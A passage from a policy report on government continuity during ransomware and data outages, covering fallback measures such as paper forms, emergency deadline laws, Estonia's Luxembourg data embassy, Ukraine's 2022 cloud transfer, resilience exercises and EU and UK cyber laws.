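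The spare staff directory would be small, with accounts only for recovery teams and the people who run vital services. It must share no passwords, administrators or network links with the main directory, and staff would use it only from clean laptops. Otherwise, they could have to switch off both directories, as Costa Rica's hospitals had to do with their first and second health records.

A standby directory for a few hundred users needs only modest equipment, but someone has to remove the accounts of staff who leave, install updates and test logins for years without an emergency. None of the national cases includes a documented example of such a directory taking over. The closest evidence is from Ireland, where the health service had written plans for rebuilding its main directory and rebuilt it within days.

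### Printed forms and phone numbers

Printed forms are the best-tested fallback, since customs officers, hospitals and courts have all used them for weeks. A good form has a serial number, space for the exact time and the same fields in the same order as the computer system. When the agency designs the forms, it should also write the program that will import them. RECOPE, Costa Rica's fuel company, had to write its import program after its outage.

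Staff also need printed phone numbers for colleagues, suppliers and banks, along with network diagrams and the order in which to restart systems. Printing 500 pages for each of 1,000 offices would cost €25,000 at 5 cents a page. Keeping the pages current costs more, because phone numbers and rules change every year.

Agencies can also design temporary online forms after an outage begins, as South Korea's disease agency did. Paper forms are still worth preparing in advance because they work without an internet connection or malware-free computers.

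### Power to extend deadlines and pay from old lists

Costa Rica and Romania extended deadlines during their outages, but had to work out many of the rules as they went along. A standing law could extend every affected deadline by the number of days the system was down, as Romania's land registry did for its extracts. It could also let a minister order payments from an old list, protect officials who follow that order, and limit how quickly the state can take back an overpayment.

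A government can draft such a law in advance at little cost. The main risk is that it could misuse the law by declaring an outage to delay refunds or avoid its own legal deadlines. An independent body should confirm that the system is down, and the power should expire unless parliament renews it. The measures themselves have been tried in real outages, but mostly in improvised form.

### Agreements for foreign response teams

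Foreign specialists helped in Costa Rica, and Ireland's health service hired an outside company on the day of its attack. A government can agree in advance with an outside team on who may call it in, which systems it may enter, where it may take copies of data, and who pays for any damage it causes. Otherwise, lawyers may be negotiating these terms while the intruder is still in the network.

A contract that guarantees a response usually includes an annual fee, while an agreement between governments may cost little until someone uses it. Neither increases the number of specialists, so if several countries are attacked together, the order of priority in the contract matters more than the promised arrival time. Under the EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, which came into force in 2025, member states can request help from a reserve of private response companies. Outside help has proved useful in real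 lockouts, but no published comparison shows how many days an advance agreement saves.

### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia has no paper originals of its laws or land registry, according to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, so it has a particular reason to keep copies abroad. It uses a data embassy, a room of Estonian servers in a Luxembourg data centre. e-Estonia (2020), the government's promotional service, lists ten datasets chosen for copying, including the treasury system, the population register and the pension insurance register.

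The legal basis is the Republic of Estonia and Grand Duchy of Luxembourg's *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, which the two prime ministers signed on 20 June 2017. Its preamble states that the Vienna Convention, the treaty that protects ordinary embassies, "is not sufficient" for hosting data. The agreement therefore provides that:

- Luxembourg's police, courts and other authorities may not enter the room without Estonia's approval, except in an emergency such as a fire;
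- the data count as Estonian archives, and nobody may search or seize them;
- Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process;
- Luxembourg must protect the room as well as it protects its own premises;
- either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice.

The agreement also requires Luxembourg to keep the archives safe if Estonia has no identifiable representative, for example because another country has occupied it. Luxembourg may then hand them only to a legal representative of Estonia. Three arbitrators decide any dispute between the two governments about the agreement.

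A copy abroad is useful only if it is complete, recent and possible to run. In 2018 Estonia planned to start with only backups and add the ability to run services later, according to ERR News' *National audit office identifies weaknesses in critical database care*. Auditors found that the state had no detailed risk analysis or action plan for its critical databases. The Baltic Times' *Estonian parlt committee discusses safe preservation of critical databases* reported that five of those databases had no copy abroad. A year later, Estonian officials said they updated the Luxembourg copies continuously, but that the frequency varied by case (Euronews, 2019).

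e-Estonia now says the embassy can also operate the most critical services. Estonia does not appear to have needed it for that in a real emergency, so this remains a claim about what the equipment can do.

Estonia's data embassy protects very well against a fire, an invasion or a seizure order. Its legal immunity does not keep out malicious software, so against ransomware Estonia also needs older copies of its data that nobody can change from its main network.

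Nighat (2026) also objects, in *Data embassies*, that a data embassy can leave a state dependent on foreign companies. Microsoft helped to develop Estonia's, and Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia supported its infrastructure. Most governments also run their domestic systems on foreign hardware and software, so this dependence is real but not specific to copies kept abroad. Even with a treaty on who may enter the server room, the state still has to secure spare parts, updates and people who can run the machines.

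Monaco has followed Estonia's model because it covers only about two square kilometres, and a disaster that destroyed one data centre there could easily reach a second. Monaco signed an agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

### Ukraine moves its data during an invasion

Ukraine did not have years to negotiate a treaty, and its rules had largely kept government data on servers inside the country. Parliament passed a law on cloud services on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. On 12 March, the cabinet allowed ministries to store state registers in foreign data centres while martial law lasted.

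Ukrainian officials copied data onto suitcase-sized storage devices that Amazon sent through Poland. Amazon later said it had moved more than ten petabytes for government bodies, universities and businesses, about twelve times what South Korea lost on its staff drive. Microsoft also moved government systems to its data centres elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft reported that an early Russian missile strike had hit a Ukrainian government data centre, and storing data far away can prevent that kind of loss.

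Estonia protects its copies with its own room and a treaty that keeps the host country's authorities out. Ukraine relied instead on an emergency change to its own rules and on agreements with companies, which could not give its copies diplomatic immunity. This let it move much faster but left the copies more exposed to foreign courts and to the companies' decisions. The companies also provided much of the service free, which another country could not count on.

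Commercial clouds can also become targets. Nighat describes drone strikes on Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026, after which airports and a stock exchange stopped working. A government that moves everything to one foreign site still depends on a single site.

Ukraine's transfer is the strongest real test of moving state data abroad at short notice. It is weaker evidence about recovery from a cyberattack, because it is unclear whether the registers that hackers attacked in December 2024 had copies abroad.

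### Exercises without data connections

The National Audit Office of Estonia published an audit in January 2026 on whether critical services would work during a data outage. It found that some could run at an essential level without data transmission between sites.

The National Audit Office of Estonia found that officials had not always fixed the faults their exercises revealed. The responsible ministry had not always documented its analysis of the results either, so auditors could not see why it had chosen particular corrections. The ministry's emergency plan gave priority to restoring connections at emergency call centres, but lacked instructions for how telephone companies should apply its principles.

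Losing a connection is also easier to handle than losing a computer. A clinic whose internet fails may still have patients' records on a local server, but ransomware could lock that server too. Estonia's results are therefore encouraging for cut cables but provide much less evidence about a lockout.

A better exercise for a lockout would have one office work for two days without its computers or shared files. Suppose its staff normally handle 1,000 cases a day but manage only 400 on paper. The office would know that a 60-day outage would leave 36,000 cases waiting, and could decide beforehand which 400 to handle each day. It should also time how long staff take to enter the paper cases into the system afterwards.

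Exercises that involve only one agency can miss shared weaknesses. If ten agencies each plan to call the same supplier, each could pass its own exercise, but all ten could fail if they needed that supplier at once. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* found that Britain's plans were largely out of date because they dealt with one emergency at a time. The committee recommended regular tests of national and local plans, and stress tests across several sectors, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026).

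### What the law requires

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, covers central government bodies as well as sectors such as energy and health. It requires organisations to manage backups and plan for disaster recovery and crises, and it makes senior managers responsible for security. The directive sets no deadline for a pension office to resume payments, so an agency can comply even if it plans to take weeks to recover.

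As a directive, NIS2 takes effect mainly through national laws, which EU member states were supposed to have in place by October 2024. Ireland missed that date. Its government did not approve publication of a bill to apply NIS2 until 2026, five years after the attack on its health service (Irish Legal News, *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published*).

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had not become law by 5 December 2026. The government introduced it in November 2025, and the House of Commons passed it in June 2026 (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). Enforcement is not expected until 2028 (Martin, *UK’s long-awaited National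 Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, 2026).

| | NIS2 | British bill |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious incident | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller report | Within 72 hours, then a final report after a month | Within 72 hours |
| Top fine | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover | £17 million or 4% of turnover |
| Responsibility of senior managers | Direct, with compulsory training | No equivalent duty |

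Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, notes that the bill does not itself require organisations to test their resilience, though later codes of practice may. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, points out that the bill also leaves out most of the public sector. It would reach ministries mainly through their suppliers, including data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. Martin also quotes a senior official in the Government Cyber Unit, who described "extremely low levels of resilience" in government and the wider public sector.

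Britain plans to put its ban on ransom payments into a separate National Security Bill (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). Medium and large organisations would also have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours and again after 28 days.

These laws focus on preventing and reporting attacks. Early reports can warn other agencies and bring help sooner, but they do not keep services such as pension payments running. South Korea's new importance grades come closer to requiring continuity, because each grade has a recovery time objective.

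### What can a small or poor country afford?

Estonia has only about 1.4 million people, but it is much richer than most countries that might copy its data embassy. Nighat argues that the embassy also relied on decades of investment in digital services, a stable host and the protection of EU law. Many poorer countries have none of these. In 2019, Estonia was paying Luxembourg €200,000–300,000 a year for hosting, according to Euronews. That was about 0.2% of the €123 million that Estonia's public authorities spent on IT that year, a total reported in ERR News' *Estonia's public IT spending and investments doubled in 6 years, finds audit*. But the fee is a poor guide to the full cost, which also includes equipment, software and staff.

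The objection is therefore valid for the most advanced measures. Running a live second data centre, maintaining a separate site abroad and employing analysts around the clock all require money every year and staff who are hard to hire.

Even a poor country can take the cheap measures. It can print forms and phone lists, pass a law on deadlines and the use of old payment lists, and keep each month's pension and payroll files on encrypted disks in two locked cupboards. It can also test one vital system a month with its existing staff. These measures would not prevent an attack or restore the tax system quickly, but they would let the state keep paying people while specialists worked on recovery.

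Countries can also share expensive preparations. Central America's regional secretariat built a substitute export form for Costa Rica within a week. Neighbouring countries could prepare such forms together or share the cost of a response team. They would need to agree beforehand who gets help first, and keep their administrator accounts separate so that one intruder could not reach every country's systems.

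Poor countries have a stronger reason to prepare than rich ones because they have less cash and credit to carry them through an outage. A government with three weeks of reserves needs a usable payment list before the reserves run out.
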